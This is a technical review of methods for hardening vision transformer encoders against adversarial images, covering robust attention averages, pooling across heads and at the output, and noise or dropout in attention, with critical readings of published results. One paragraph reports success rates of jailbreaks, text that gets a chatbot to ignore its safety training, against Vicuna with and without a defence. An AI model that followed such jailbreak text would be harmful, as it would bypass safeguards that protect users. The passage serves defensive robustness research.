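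Resisting outliers may not explain much of the gain. When Han and colleagues raised the Huber threshold to a = 1, the weights of any two keys could differ by at most a factor of 1.4, so the layer should have behaved almost like the standard one. Its accuracy under PGD, 41.96%, was close to the standard model's, but its clean accuracy, 70.34%, was nearly two points lower. Something other than the treatment of outliers therefore changes accuracy by about as much as the method gains. Part of the cause could be the algorithm's first step, which normalises the keys. QUEST, which does little more than normalise the keys, gained 1.6 points under PGD in a similar test.

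Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD to 46.37% but reduced clean accuracy to 71.45%, a mild trade-off. The projected variant behaves similarly over part of the range of β. At β = 1.05 it had 74.25% clean accuracy and 42.31% under PGD, but raising β from 1.4 to 2 lowered both accuracies.

The projected variant reduced the mean corruption error on common corruptions from 71.14 to 68.34. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, the error rate fell from 96.89% to 61.39%, but most of that drop is probably due to a weak baseline. *Elliptical Attention*, a later paper by Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), measured an error rate of 67.78% for a standard model of the same size with exactly the same clean accuracy.

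### ProTransformer

Retraining a large encoder to gain two or three points is unattractive. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, designed a robust average that developers can put into an existing model without any training. It keeps the ordinary attention weights and minimises

Σ aⱼρ(‖vⱼ − z‖)

where ρ is a penalty that grows more slowly than the square. Each penalty leads to a factor by which the layer multiplies a value's attention weight, depending on its distance r from the current average:

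| Penalty | Factor at distance r |
|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 1/r |
| Huber | 1 up to δ, then δ/r |
| Minimax concave penalty (MCP) | 1/r − 1/γ up to γ, then 0 |
| Huber-MCP | 1 up to δ, then falling to 0 at γ |

The solver starts from the ordinary weighted average. It measures every value's distance from that average, computes the factors, and takes a new average with the adjusted weights:

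z ← Σ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼwⱼ

It repeats this K times, usually three. On the ten numbers from before, with the Huber penalty and δ = 1, the estimate moves from 10.9 to 2.21, then to 1.14 and 1.11. Hou and colleagues prove that no step increases the total penalty.

MCP is the most aggressive of the four and can misfire. If every value is further than γ from the starting average, all the factors are zero, and the published code sets the average to zero for that step. With γ = 4, the ten numbers are such a case, because even the nine ones are 9.9 away from the mean. (The next step happens to recover, since zero is close to 1.)

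Standard attention needs about 2N²D operations for N tokens with vectors of length D, and the robust version needs (1 + 2K)N²D. That is 3.5 times as many for K = 3 and 9.5 times as many for K = 9. The rest of the network needs the same number of operations as before, so the whole model slows down by a smaller factor. The language model BERT took 14.3 milliseconds per text with K = 3, compared with 6.1 without the defence.

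The headline result is for a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues report 98.40% clean accuracy for the MCP version, and 77.39%, 48.11% and 33.40% under PGD at 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. No single model achieved all four. The row combines the best figure from each of several settings, which look quite different one by one:

| Setting | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
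|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 98.74% | 34.61% | 1.83% | 0.26% |
| Huber, K = 3, δ = 9 | 98.75% | 34.98% | 1.86% | 0.18% |
| MCP, K = 3, γ = 2 | 98.40% | 56.41% | 6.19% | 2.95% |
| MCP, K = 3, γ = 4 | 95.79% | 65.15% | 12.65% | 6.47% |
| MCP, K = 6, γ = 4 | 92.56% | 77.39% | 43.34% | 28.94% |
| MCP, K = 9, γ = 4 | 90.76% | 75.56% | 48.11% | 33.17% |

The setting that preserves clean accuracy offers almost no protection at 4/255, and the most robust setting misclassifies about seven times as many clean images as the standard model. This trade-off could still be worthwhile for a defence that needs no training, if the robustness is real.

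There are reasons to doubt this result. The attack ran for only seven steps, and its step size was 2/255, so at a budget of 1/255 a single step could move a pixel value from one end of the allowed range to the other. The effect of K is also suspicious. Hou and colleagues found in simulations that the solver gets close to its final answer within three steps. If that held here, six more steps would hardly change the model, but at γ = 4 they raised accuracy at 4/255 from 12.65% to 48.11%. The solver may converge more slowly on image tokens, or the longer chain of divisions and cut-offs may make the gradient harder for PGD to follow. An attack without gradients, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, would help distinguish these explanations, but the image tests use only FGSM and PGD.

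On ImageNet, MCP raised accuracy under PGD from 30.2% to 65.6% at 1/255 and from 0.1% to 23.1% at 4/255, while clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.6%. The Huber penalty, which barely helped on CIFAR-10, raised accuracy here to 51.6% and 15.1% at the same two perturbation sizes. The results in these rows may also come from different settings.

For language models, Hou and colleagues did test attacks designed against the defence. They attacked Vicuna, a chatbot, with jailbreaks, strings of text that get a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks prepared on the undefended model worked on it 91.8% of the time and on a Huber version only 1.8% of the time. When the attacker optimised the text against the defended model, the success rate was 78.6%, compared with 87.4% for the undefended one. Vision encoders may behave differently, but the rise from 1.8% to 78.6% suggests that image results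 based on standard attacks could overstate robustness.

### Elliptical attention

Nielsen and colleagues also treat attention as regression, but they keep the ordinary average and change how they measure the distance between query and key. Suppose the temperature on a mountainside depends only on height. To estimate the temperature at one spot, it helps to include readings from anywhere at the same height, even distant ones, because more readings average out more noise. An ordinary distance would give the distant readings less weight.

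Elliptical attention therefore gives each coordinate its own importance mᵢ:

softmax(QMKᵀ/√d)V, with M = diag(m₁, …, m_d)

To estimate mᵢ, the importance of coordinate i, the layer compares that coordinate of the value vectors with the same coordinate in the previous layer, averages the absolute change over the tokens, and divides by the largest such average. A coordinate that barely changes has an importance close to zero. The calculation adds no learned parameters and starts at the second layer.

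The estimate uses changes in the values to judge how important each coordinate of the keys is. The supporting proof makes the strong assumption that coordinate i of the value depends only on coordinate i of the key. Nothing in a transformer enforces this, because separate learned matrices produce the keys and the values. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that using values from different layers makes the estimate prone to noise.

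Their robustness theorem only bounds how far the output moves when the query changes while the keys and values stay fixed, but an attack on an image changes all three. The bound is tighter than for standard attention because no mᵢ exceeds 1, but this improvement comes partly from smaller scores. If nearly all the mᵢ were 0.5, the layer would behave almost the same as standard attention with a softmax temperature of 2.

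Govindarajan and colleagues later repeated the experiment on ViT-Tiny, so there are two sets of results at 1/255:

| Experiment | Attention | Clean | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues | Standard | 72.23% | 41.84% | 48.34% | 26.08% |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Elliptical | 72.36% | 44.96% | 56.55% | 27.45% |
| Govindarajan and colleagues | Standard | 72.50% | 43.65% | 47.17% | 26.57% |
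| Govindarajan and colleagues | Elliptical | 71.53% | 46.30% | 57.96% | 27.35% |

The original and repeat results agree well on attacked images. Elliptical attention gains 8 to 11 points under SPSA, about 3 under PGD and roughly 1 under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three. Clean accuracy fell by one point in the repeat but rose very slightly in the original. On common corruptions, elliptical attention did slightly worse than standard attention, with a mean corruption error of 73.59 compared with 72.21.

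Nielsen and colleagues present their method as more robust under PGD than earlier ones based on density estimation, and their table lists 41.38% for one such attention layer. But the reweighting methods in the original paper scored between 44.15% and 44.51%, so the advantage over the best of them is about half a point, and the projected variant was better on clean images and under FGSM.

### When no token is an outlier

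Robust averages rely on the contamination model, in which most observations are clean and a small share comes from a different distribution. Han and colleagues list this as a limitation of their reweighting methods, because the model's assumptions about the contamination may not hold in every setting. A sticker on 4 of 196 patches fits the model well, at least in the first layer, where it contaminates 2% of the patch tokens, but a dense perturbation doesn't fit because it contaminates all of them.

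If all the values shift by the same amount, a robust average shifts by that amount too, just as ordinary attention does. Moving z with the values leaves every distance ‖vⱼ − z‖ unchanged, so the shifted z is still the best one, whichever penalty the layer uses. Adding 0.5 to all ten numbers in the example moves the mean from 10.9 to 11.4, the median from 1 to 1.5 and the Huber estimate from 1.11 to 1.61. Reweighting by density doesn't remove the shift either, because the bumps move together and keep their distances from one another.

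Most of the attacks in the AVERT experiments depended on such a shared shift. Real perturbations also push tokens in different directions, but if each push is small, every distance stays below the threshold and the Huber estimate equals the ordinary average. A median would be worse than the average at cancelling small random errors. Its variance is about 57% higher for a large set of normally distributed numbers.

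A perturbation spread evenly across the pixels need not stay even inside the network, because later layers may amplify it in some tokens far more than in others. The success of Gradient Token Masking suggests that dense attacks on vision-language models can depend on a few tokens. If a vision encoder behaves similarly, a robust average in its deeper layers would have outliers to suppress. Hou and colleagues found that attacked tokens do lie further from the average, but they tested this in BERT, on film reviews in which the attacker had replaced individual words. Measuring the same distances in a vision transformer before and after PGD would be easy and would largely settle whether the same happens there.

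Even against a sticker, the result depends on how a method defines the majority. The density methods go by the number of patches, so four attacked patches are always a minority. ProTransformer goes by each patch's share of the attention. With the absolute-distance penalty, a patch that holds more than half of a token's attention completely determines the result, and all the other patches are treated as outliers. In the 196-patch example, suppose that the other 195 patches have identical values. A sticker with 43% of the attention then contributes nothing, as intended, but one with 94% determines the whole result, which is worse than the ordinary average.

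The same arithmetic applies to a patch with a printed digit on a plain background. If the digit has 43% of the attention, the robust average removes it. This may partly explain why clean accuracy falls as the MCP solver takes more steps. The loss could be greater for a language model that has to read small text than for a classifier of CIFAR-10 pictures, where one object usually fills the frame.

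These three papers use only dense attacks on images, so they don't test the robust averages against stickers, the kind of attack the averages are best suited to resist. The closest test is on text, where an attack replaces some words with the meaningless token "AAA". Han and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The attack raised it from 34.3 to 74.6 for a standard transformer, but only from 34.7 to 52.1 with median-of-means. This benefit is far larger than any of their methods showed under PGD on images, as the outlier theory would predict.

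The baseline is again in doubt. Nielsen and colleagues report the same figures and give the share of replaced words as 2.5%. When Govindarajan and colleagues replaced 2.5% of the words at random, a standard transformer of the same size reached a perplexity of 46.4, which is better than the earlier result for the model with median-of-means. The words replaced in the earlier experiment may have been more damaging, because they were chosen by a search.

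## Averaging across attention heads and at the encoder's output

The robust averages in the previous section combine tokens within a single head. Pathade's "robust attention pooling" averages across heads instead, so that a layer doesn't depend on any one of them. Many encoders also average at the end to turn 196 patch tokens into one vector.

### What a plain average loses

An ordinary layer already pools its heads, as a sum with learned coefficients:

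output = Σₕ AₕVₕOₕ

where Aₕ is head h's attention map, Vₕ its values and Oₕ its own output matrix. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) puts an adjustable gate in front of each term, so that closing a gate removes the head. Ordinary training can do something similar by shrinking Oₕ. A plain average gives up this freedom, and how much it loses depends on where the averaging happens.

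If the layer averages the 12 attention maps of the Base model, every head uses the same map Ā, and the sum becomes Ā Σₕ VₕOₕ. If it averages the heads' outputs before the output matrix, 12 vectors of length 64 become one, so the update can vary in at most 64 directions instead of 768. In a pretrained encoder this would also average unrelated quantities, because training doesn't make the fifth number in one head's output mean the same as the fifth number in another's. Averaging after the output matrices only divides the existing sum by 12, which weakens good and bad heads equally.

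If one head gives 94% of its attention to a patch with a printed digit, and the other 11 spread theirs evenly and give it 0.5% each, the averaged map gives the patch 8.3%. This reduction would be welcome if the patch were a sticker, but averaging reduces attention to the digit just as much.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a model gains from having several heads. The researchers trained DeiT Tiny with different numbers of heads, shortening each head's vectors to keep the total length the same, and attacked the models with one-step FGSM.

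| Heads per layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.0% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 17.6% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 24.6% | 25.2% | 24.7% |

Going from one head to eight added 4.9 points of clean accuracy and 7.6 points of accuracy under attack. A layer that averages its heads' attention maps resembles a one-head layer, so it could lose some of both gains. The comparison is imperfect because an average of several maps can still focus on several places at once.

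### Errors that the heads share

The statistical case for averaging is that independent errors cancel. Suppose h heads estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (h − 1)ρ)/h

This is the same as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/h. The second part shrinks as the number of heads grows, while the first, which comes from errors the heads have in common, stays however many heads there are. For 16 heads:

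| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06σ² |
| 0.2 | 0.25σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.53σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.81σ² |
| 1 | σ² |

At ρ = 0.8, the typical size of the error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by only 10%.

An attack on the image tends to produce correlated errors across the heads in a layer because they all compute their queries, keys and values from the same tokens. The heads use different matrices, so their errors need not be identical, but the attacker can search for a change that causes harmful errors in many heads at once. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their patch attack also worked well when it maximised the mean attention score over all heads and layers. They suggest this is partly because vision transformers normalise the tokens before each attention layer, which makes the heads behave more alike.

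The formula also overstates how much averaging helps against an attack, because it covers only random errors that average to zero. If an attack shifts all 16 estimates by 1 and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.25 but leaves the shift at 1.

Worst-case bounds lead to the same conclusion. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) bounds how far a layer's output can move when its input changes, and its bound for a sum of heads grows with the number of heads, h. Dividing the sum by h removes that growth, but only lowers the bound to that of a typical single head.

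This problem came up earlier in research on ensembles, which are groups of separately parameterised networks that vote on an answer. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) criticised defences that average the networks' outputs but ignore how the networks interact. They trained the networks to differ in the probabilities they give to the classes other than the top one, which made it harder for one adversarial image to fool them all. This works because the networks can still agree on the right class while disagreeing about the wrong ones. Making attention heads more diverse would also reduce the correlation between their errors, but because the heads have no common right answer, it would leave less common content for an average to preserve.

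*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) provides limited evidence of this trade-off. In the last layer of an ordinary DeiT Small, the heads' attention maps for the class token were mostly sparse and similar to each other. After adversarial training at 4/255, different heads responded to different parts of the image, so averaging would discard more in the adversarially trained model. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, and similar maps don't prove that the heads' errors are correlated.

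### One bad head

Taking the mean across heads offers limited protection even if an attack corrupts only one head, because one extreme value can move the mean any distance. The median and the trimmed mean limit that effect. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines both for vectors, one coordinate at a time. The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With 16 heads and β = 1/8, it drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the remaining 12, so two corrupted heads can't move it arbitrarily far.

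That paper is about training on many machines, some of which may send false gradients. Honest machines all estimate the same gradient, so an extreme value is suspicious. In a transformer, however, the extreme value may come from the only head that has detected the digit, and the trimmed mean would remove it. (The median-of-means attention of Han and colleagues avoids this problem because it takes its median over blocks of tokens within a head.) Neither estimator helps if the attack shifts most of the heads together.

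As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test of averaging across heads, by mean or median, as a defence. The closest evidence comes from experiments that remove heads one at a time or measure what each contributes.

### What individual heads contribute

A plain average gives harmful heads the same weight as useful ones, which is questionable even without an attack. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off each of the 144 heads in a Base-size CLIP encoder, one at a time, and tested how well the encoder matched images with texts. Removing a single harmful head raised mean recall, the share of correct matches found, by up to 1.2%. Removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further.

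In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the Shapley values, on attacked images, of the first-layer heads in FARE, the CLIP encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues hardened with adversarial training. A head's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it joins the other heads, taken over every order in which they could join. Suppose accuracy is 0% without heads A and B, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. A adds 30 points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its value is 35. B's value is 25, and the two add up to the full 60. Shapley values account for heads that are useful only in combination, which switching off one head at a time can miss.

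On adversarial images from Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, the heads that contributed most to robustness concentrated on plain white regions. The few heads with negative values spread their attention more widely and followed the image's content, as in ordinary CLIP. Averaging all heads equally would give these few slightly too much influence, but it would do more harm by reducing the influence of the strongest heads.

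Nie and colleagues call this causal evidence that ignoring texture in favour of stable regions produces robustness. The Shapley values support a causal claim about the heads because they measure the effect of including or removing them. But the white-region explanation is based on inspecting the attention maps of the top heads, and those heads may have other properties in common. They also belong to a first attention block whose output barely depends on the image, so they are a poor model for heads that must recognise something.

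The clearest evidence for a single point of failure comes from typographic attacks, in which someone puts a misleading word on an object or picture, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found that some heads in CLIP responded disproportionately to such text. When they masked CLIP's heads one at a time, masking a few of the heads changed accuracy by more than 15%. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether accuracy rose or fell, so the result shows that CLIP depends heavily on those heads, but not that removing them is a defence.

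*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that reweighting or removing harmful attention circuits made CLIP considerably better at classifying images that contain misleading text, and vision-language models better at answering questions about them. This is nearly the opposite of plain averaging, because it changes only particular parts of the network. It may also hurt performance where a model needs to read, since the parts that respond to misleading text may be the same ones that process accurate text.

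Jia and colleagues found no consistent pattern across heads for the difficult natural photographs in ImageNet-A or for generated scenes designed to confuse a classifier. They conclude that pruning or reweighting heads has limited promise for these images. They also found no strong biases in individual heads in SigLIP 2 or BLIP-2, another vision-language model. They didn't test dense perturbations, so their results don't show whether those attacks depend on a few heads.

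### Pooling at the output

Dosovitskiy and colleagues first found that averaging the patch tokens performed very poorly compared with using the class token. They attributed the whole difference to the learning rate, since the two methods worked about equally well when each had a suitable rate. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) found the class token best for classification among methods without learned pooling weights, though its lead over averaging narrowed in larger models.

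Averaging also saves a little computation, as *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) points out, because no class token has to exchange attention with the patches. With 196 patches, leaving out the class token makes each attention map only about 1% smaller.

Mao and colleagues found that replacing DeiT Tiny's class token with average pooling raised accuracy under FGSM from 22.3% to 28.4%, and clean accuracy from 72.2% to 72.4%. A plausible reason is that the classifier no longer depends on one token's attention, and a patch token that is still corrupted at the encoder's output makes up only 0.5% of the average. But if a sticker's effect has already spread through attention to all 196 tokens, averaging them won't remove it. FGSM is also a weak test, and the gain could shrink under AutoAttack, as QUEST's did.

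Output pooling doesn't help a language model that receives all the patch tokens, and switching an existing CLIP encoder to another kind of pooling would require retraining.

### Gaussian noise and 1,174 models

The theory of pooling is much firmer for random noise. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) consider k values with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Average pooling has an expected error of zero and a variance of σ²/k, which is the earlier formula with ρ = 0. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so it tends to select one that the noise has increased. If four clean values are equal, max pooling overestimates them by 1.03σ on average and has a mean squared error of 1.55σ², compared with 0.25σ² for average pooling. With 36 equal values, the mean squared errors are 4.72σ² and 0.03σ², respectively.

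Averaging 196 patch tokens would reduce the noise variance to 0.005σ² if the tokens' errors were independent. They aren't, because the tokens have exchanged information in every layer. With a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of errors, the variance would be 0.80σ².

The noise must also average to zero. Kim, Kawano and colleagues give the example of noise that turns a share q of the pixels black or white with equal probability. This noise shifts the average of an area with brightness x by q(½ − x). If 10% of the pixels change in an area with brightness 0.9, the average falls by 0.04 however large the area is. A median recovers the original brightness of a uniform area as long as the noise affects fewer than half its pixels.

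The researchers added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and compared the rankings of 1,174 pretrained models before and after. They list four design choices linked to noise resistance: average pooling, larger image patches, lower input resolution and ordinary supervised training instead of CLIP's. However, their reported pooling comparisons used convolutional ResNets that they trained themselves, with the pooling inside the network instead of at the output. The table shows test accuracy for one of these, ResNet-50-D, with different pooling in its first stage.

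| Dataset | Clean, max | Clean, average | Noisy, max | Noisy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 85.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% | 53.6% |
| Caltech-101 | 80.5% | 81.6% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| Aircraft | 68.8% | 69.6% | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Birds | 67.3% | 65.9% | 26.0% | 31.1% |
| Cars | 84.8% | 83.2% | 54.8% | 55.3% |

The gain on aircraft is large, but those on Caltech-101 and cars are about the size of the variation between training runs. Using average pooling throughout the network's downsampling layers added little, and the researchers conclude that the first stage accounts for most of the benefit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for pooling at the output, where the noise has already passed through every layer. Their list of pretrained models includes vision transformers that average their patch tokens, but the published tables don't compare them with otherwise identical models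 that use a class token.

Changes in rank can also be misleading. Under noise, a supervised Base model with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places, while the 16-pixel version rose 375. Yet the 16-pixel model was more accurate on both clean images (79.2% against 74.9%) and noisy ones (62.2% against 58.4%). The 32-pixel model rose further mainly because it started near the bottom.

The finding about CLIP comes from its preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.26 to 0.28. Many supervised models divide by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as large when it enters CLIP. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP encoder on pet breeds using the other models' preprocessing, accuracy on noisy test images rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

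None of this establishes resistance to attacks, which Kim, Kawano and colleagues explicitly exclude from their study. They prove that an average of k values moves by at most 1/√k times the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). But an attacker who is allowed to change every value by ε can create a perturbation of length ε√k, and if all the changes have the same sign, the average moves by the full ε.

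### When only a few patches matter

Averaging can also obscure the signal. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) divides the tokens into those that matter for the task and distractors, which may themselves be free of noise. The best summary, measured by mean squared distance to the relevant tokens, is the average of those tokens alone. Ordinary average pooling produces this summary only if there are no distractors or if their average equals that of the relevant tokens.

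If four of 196 patches show a bird and the rest show sky, the sky patches get 98% of the weight in the overall average. A trained encoder can compensate by copying information about the bird into the sky tokens, but the same copying spreads a sticker's influence.

Brothers proposes adaptive pooling, which weights the tokens by attention from a single query. The weights approach the ideal if the relevant tokens have similar scores and all score well above the distractors. In the bird example, if the scores are equal within each group, a gap of 5 leaves 24% of the weight on the sky, while a gap of 8 leaves 1.6%. For ordinary photographs, Brothers suggests using the central patch as the query, since it usually shows the subject.

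Adaptive pooling outperformed the standard methods on noisy versions of a simulated multi-agent task, a reasoning game and CIFAR images. These experiments test distraction and noise, but an attacker could also exploit the way adaptive pooling assigns weight. A sticker with the same score as the bird would receive as much weight per patch, and a sticker in the centre of the picture would supply the query.

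## Adding noise to attention during training and use

Averaging across heads cancels only independent errors, which an attack rarely produces. Pathade's third measure adds noise to attention during training. A developer would first have to decide where to add the noise, because this determines whether a token's attention weights still add up to 1.

### Where the noise enters

Noise added to the attention scores passes through the softmax, so the weights stay positive and add up to 1, but their averages change. In the 196-patch example, a patch with a score of 8 has 94% of the attention. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score lowers the patch's average share to about 87%. As with a raised temperature, the network can undo this smoothing by learning longer queries. If longer queries double the patch's score to 16, it keeps more than 99.9% of the attention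 under the same noise.

Adding noise to the attention weights after the softmax means they no longer sum to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 196 weights makes their total vary with a standard deviation of 0.14. It also turns nearly a third of the average-sized weights negative. Dividing each weight by the new total makes them sum to 1 again, but the negative weights stay negative.

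Adding noise to the values does not change the attention weights. If each patch's value receives independent noise of standard deviation σ, the token's update receives noise of standard deviation σ√(Σaⱼ²), where aⱼ is the attention weight on patch j. This is 0.07σ when attention is even and 0.94σ when one patch has 94% of it, so training with this noise favors spreading attention out. Another option is to multiply the layer's output by a random mask after the averaging. The weights still add up to 1, but a mask that halves every entry has the same effect as halving the weights so that they add up to 0.5.

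Pathade proposes adding noise only during training. The finished encoder is deterministic and needs no extra compute to run, so any protection has to come from what the network learned. Keeping the noise on during use makes the vectors vary from run to run, and the owner may have to average several runs to get a stable answer. It also makes the attacker's gradients noisy, which can cause gradient masking unless the attacker averages over the randomness.

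### Training noise penalises average curvature

Let x be the numbers that receive the noise, L the loss, and η a vector of independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise is small,

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + gᵀη + ½ηᵀHη

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The term gᵀη averages to zero. In the last term, the product ηᵢηⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ and to σ² when they are equal, so only the diagonal of H survives:

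E[L(x + η)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

The trace tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries. Dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the average curvature of the loss over all directions. Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training without noise but with a penalty on average curvature.

The noise penalty depends on the average curvature across directions, so it can be the same whether the curvature is spread evenly or concentrated in one direction. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 50 in one of 100 directions and none in the others. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 × 50 = 0.25. A loss with a curvature of 0.5 in all 100 directions has the same penalty, but an attacker gains 100 times as much from curvature by following the one curved direction of the first loss.

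The formula no longer contains the gradient, which is what an attacker follows. Noise still penalises slopes indirectly, through the curvature of the loss function. In a two-class classifier with score w·x and loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, the Hessian of the loss has trace p(1 − p)‖w‖², so the penalty discourages large weights. But p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 50% to 0.01 at p = 99%, so noise barely penalises the slope on images that the network already classifies confidently.

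### Random and worst-case directions

A random change to an n-dimensional input typically moves a linear function √n times less than the worst change of the same length. If f(x) = w·x, the worst change of length r points along w and moves f by r‖w‖. A random change of length r has its squared length r² spread evenly, on average, over all n dimensions, so its component along w is typically r/√n and it moves f by r‖w‖/√n.

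A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values, and √n is about 388, so a random change typically has about 1/388 of the effect of the worst change of equal length. If all the weights have the same size, the same factor applies when the limit is on the change to each pixel value. To match an attack limited to 1/255 per value, random changes would have to move each value by about 388/255, which is more than the full range from black to white.

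Moving the noise into the network does not necessarily reduce this gap. The Base model's 196 patch tokens have 768 numbers each, so they also hold 150,528 values. The factor is only 14 for the 196 scores in one row of an attention map, but an attacker can't set those scores freely.

### Attention dropout

Developers have long used dropout, a kind of noise, on attention weights when training transformers, though not for security. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Applied to attention, it sets each weight to zero with probability p and divides the remaining weights by 1 − p. The weights still add up to 1 on average, but their total varies from draw to draw. For example, if p = 10% and one patch has 94% of the attention, the weights add up to about 0.06 in a tenth of the draws and about 1.10 in the rest.

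*DropAttention* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2019) instead divided the surviving weights by their actual sum. On a small set of customer reviews, a text classifier reached 80.0% accuracy without attention dropout, 78.3% with the usual rescaling and 82.8% with division by the actual sum. On the largest dataset, results with the two kinds of rescaling differed by less than 0.1 points. The paper tested only language tasks.

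For vision transformers, *DropKey* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) moves dropout before the softmax by setting randomly chosen attention scores to minus infinity. The softmax then makes the remaining weights sum to one, so no separate rescaling is needed, as *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework* (2024) points out. The result is mathematically the same as removing the chosen weights after the softmax and dividing the remaining weights by their sum.

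Unlike ordinary dropout, this reduces large weights on average. At a dropping rate of 10%, the patch with 94% of the attention receives 85% on average during training. This smoothing ends when the dropping stops, so the finished network's attention is sharper than it was during training. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network for another 50 rounds without dropping. On CIFAR-100, this raised one model's accuracy from 78.8% to 79.2%.

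DropKey's gains on ImageNet were 0.1 to 0.4 points across four models. A larger benefit appeared when the researchers removed random patches from CIFAR-100 images before attention:

| Patches removed | No dropout | Ordinary attention dropout | DropKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 78.5% | 80.1% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 28.2% | 30.2% | 32.7% |

This test closely resembles the training noise, which also hides random patches. An attacker's sticker fills a patch with chosen content instead of hiding it, and the paper includes no attacks. Yuan and colleagues' results with attention refinement also suggest that leaving random dropping on during use adds little protection against stickers.

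Dropout can also support adversarial training. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that attention dropout stabilised a fast version that was otherwise very unstable. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) instead drops gradients that flow through attention while the training attacks are computed. The encoder's computation doesn't change, so the attention weights always add up to 1. The dropping probability starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, which makes the first training attacks weak and the later ones strong.

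On CIFAR-10, this warm-up raised the Base model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.7%, and its clean accuracy from 83.2% to 84.2%. For ConViT-B, a transformer with some convolution-like attention, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.2% to 49.2%. But that model's clean accuracy without the warm-up was only 61.5%, so ordinary adversarial training had probably failed to fit it. The researchers chose the length of the warm-up separately for each model, which favours the method in close comparisons.

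### Earlier randomised defences

Most earlier noise defences were designed for convolutional networks. Parametric noise injection (2019) learns how much Gaussian noise to add in each layer during adversarial training, and Learn2Perturb (2020) alternates between training the noise and training the network. Random projection filters (2023) replace part of the first layer with random weights. CTRW (2023) draws new convolution weights, within learned limits, each time the network is used.

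*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) shows how randomness can distort the evaluation of a defence. The defence combines four vision transformers, each encrypted with a secret key. When all four were always used, accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks at 4/255 was 79.8%, the same as on clean images. The gradient-free Square Attack cut accuracy to 7.4%, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

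When the defence then used three or four of the transformers, chosen at random, accuracy under the Square Attack rose to 67.0%. That attack compares the model's outputs before and after small changes, and random variation in the outputs makes this comparison unreliable. The higher accuracy may therefore come more from disrupting the attack than from making the model safer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues randomly chose token transformations inside a single encoder so that an attacker couldn't prepare a sticker for one fixed transformation.

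### Random masks on medical images

The closest match to Pathade's wording is "randomized attention noise injection", one part of a defence called HyCAS. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, built it for convolutional networks. It has no queries, keys or softmax. "Attention" here means a random mask M with a number between 0 and 1 for every entry of a feature map h, and the output is

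h + M ⊙ h

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask thus multiplies each feature by something between 1 and 2, and nothing has to add up to 1.

HyCAS replaces each convolution with three parallel branches. One filters out fine detail and mixes the channels, another is a convolution with limited weights, and the third uses random weights. Each branch ends in a random mask, and the block outputs a weighted average of the branches. The convolutions never enlarge a change in their input and the masks at most double it, so a block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.

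The paper claims the same bound for any stack of such blocks, but a stack of ten could stretch a change by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An appendix brings the bound for the whole network down to 2 by scaling down the last layer. This scaling also shrinks the gaps between the classes' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't make attacks any harder.

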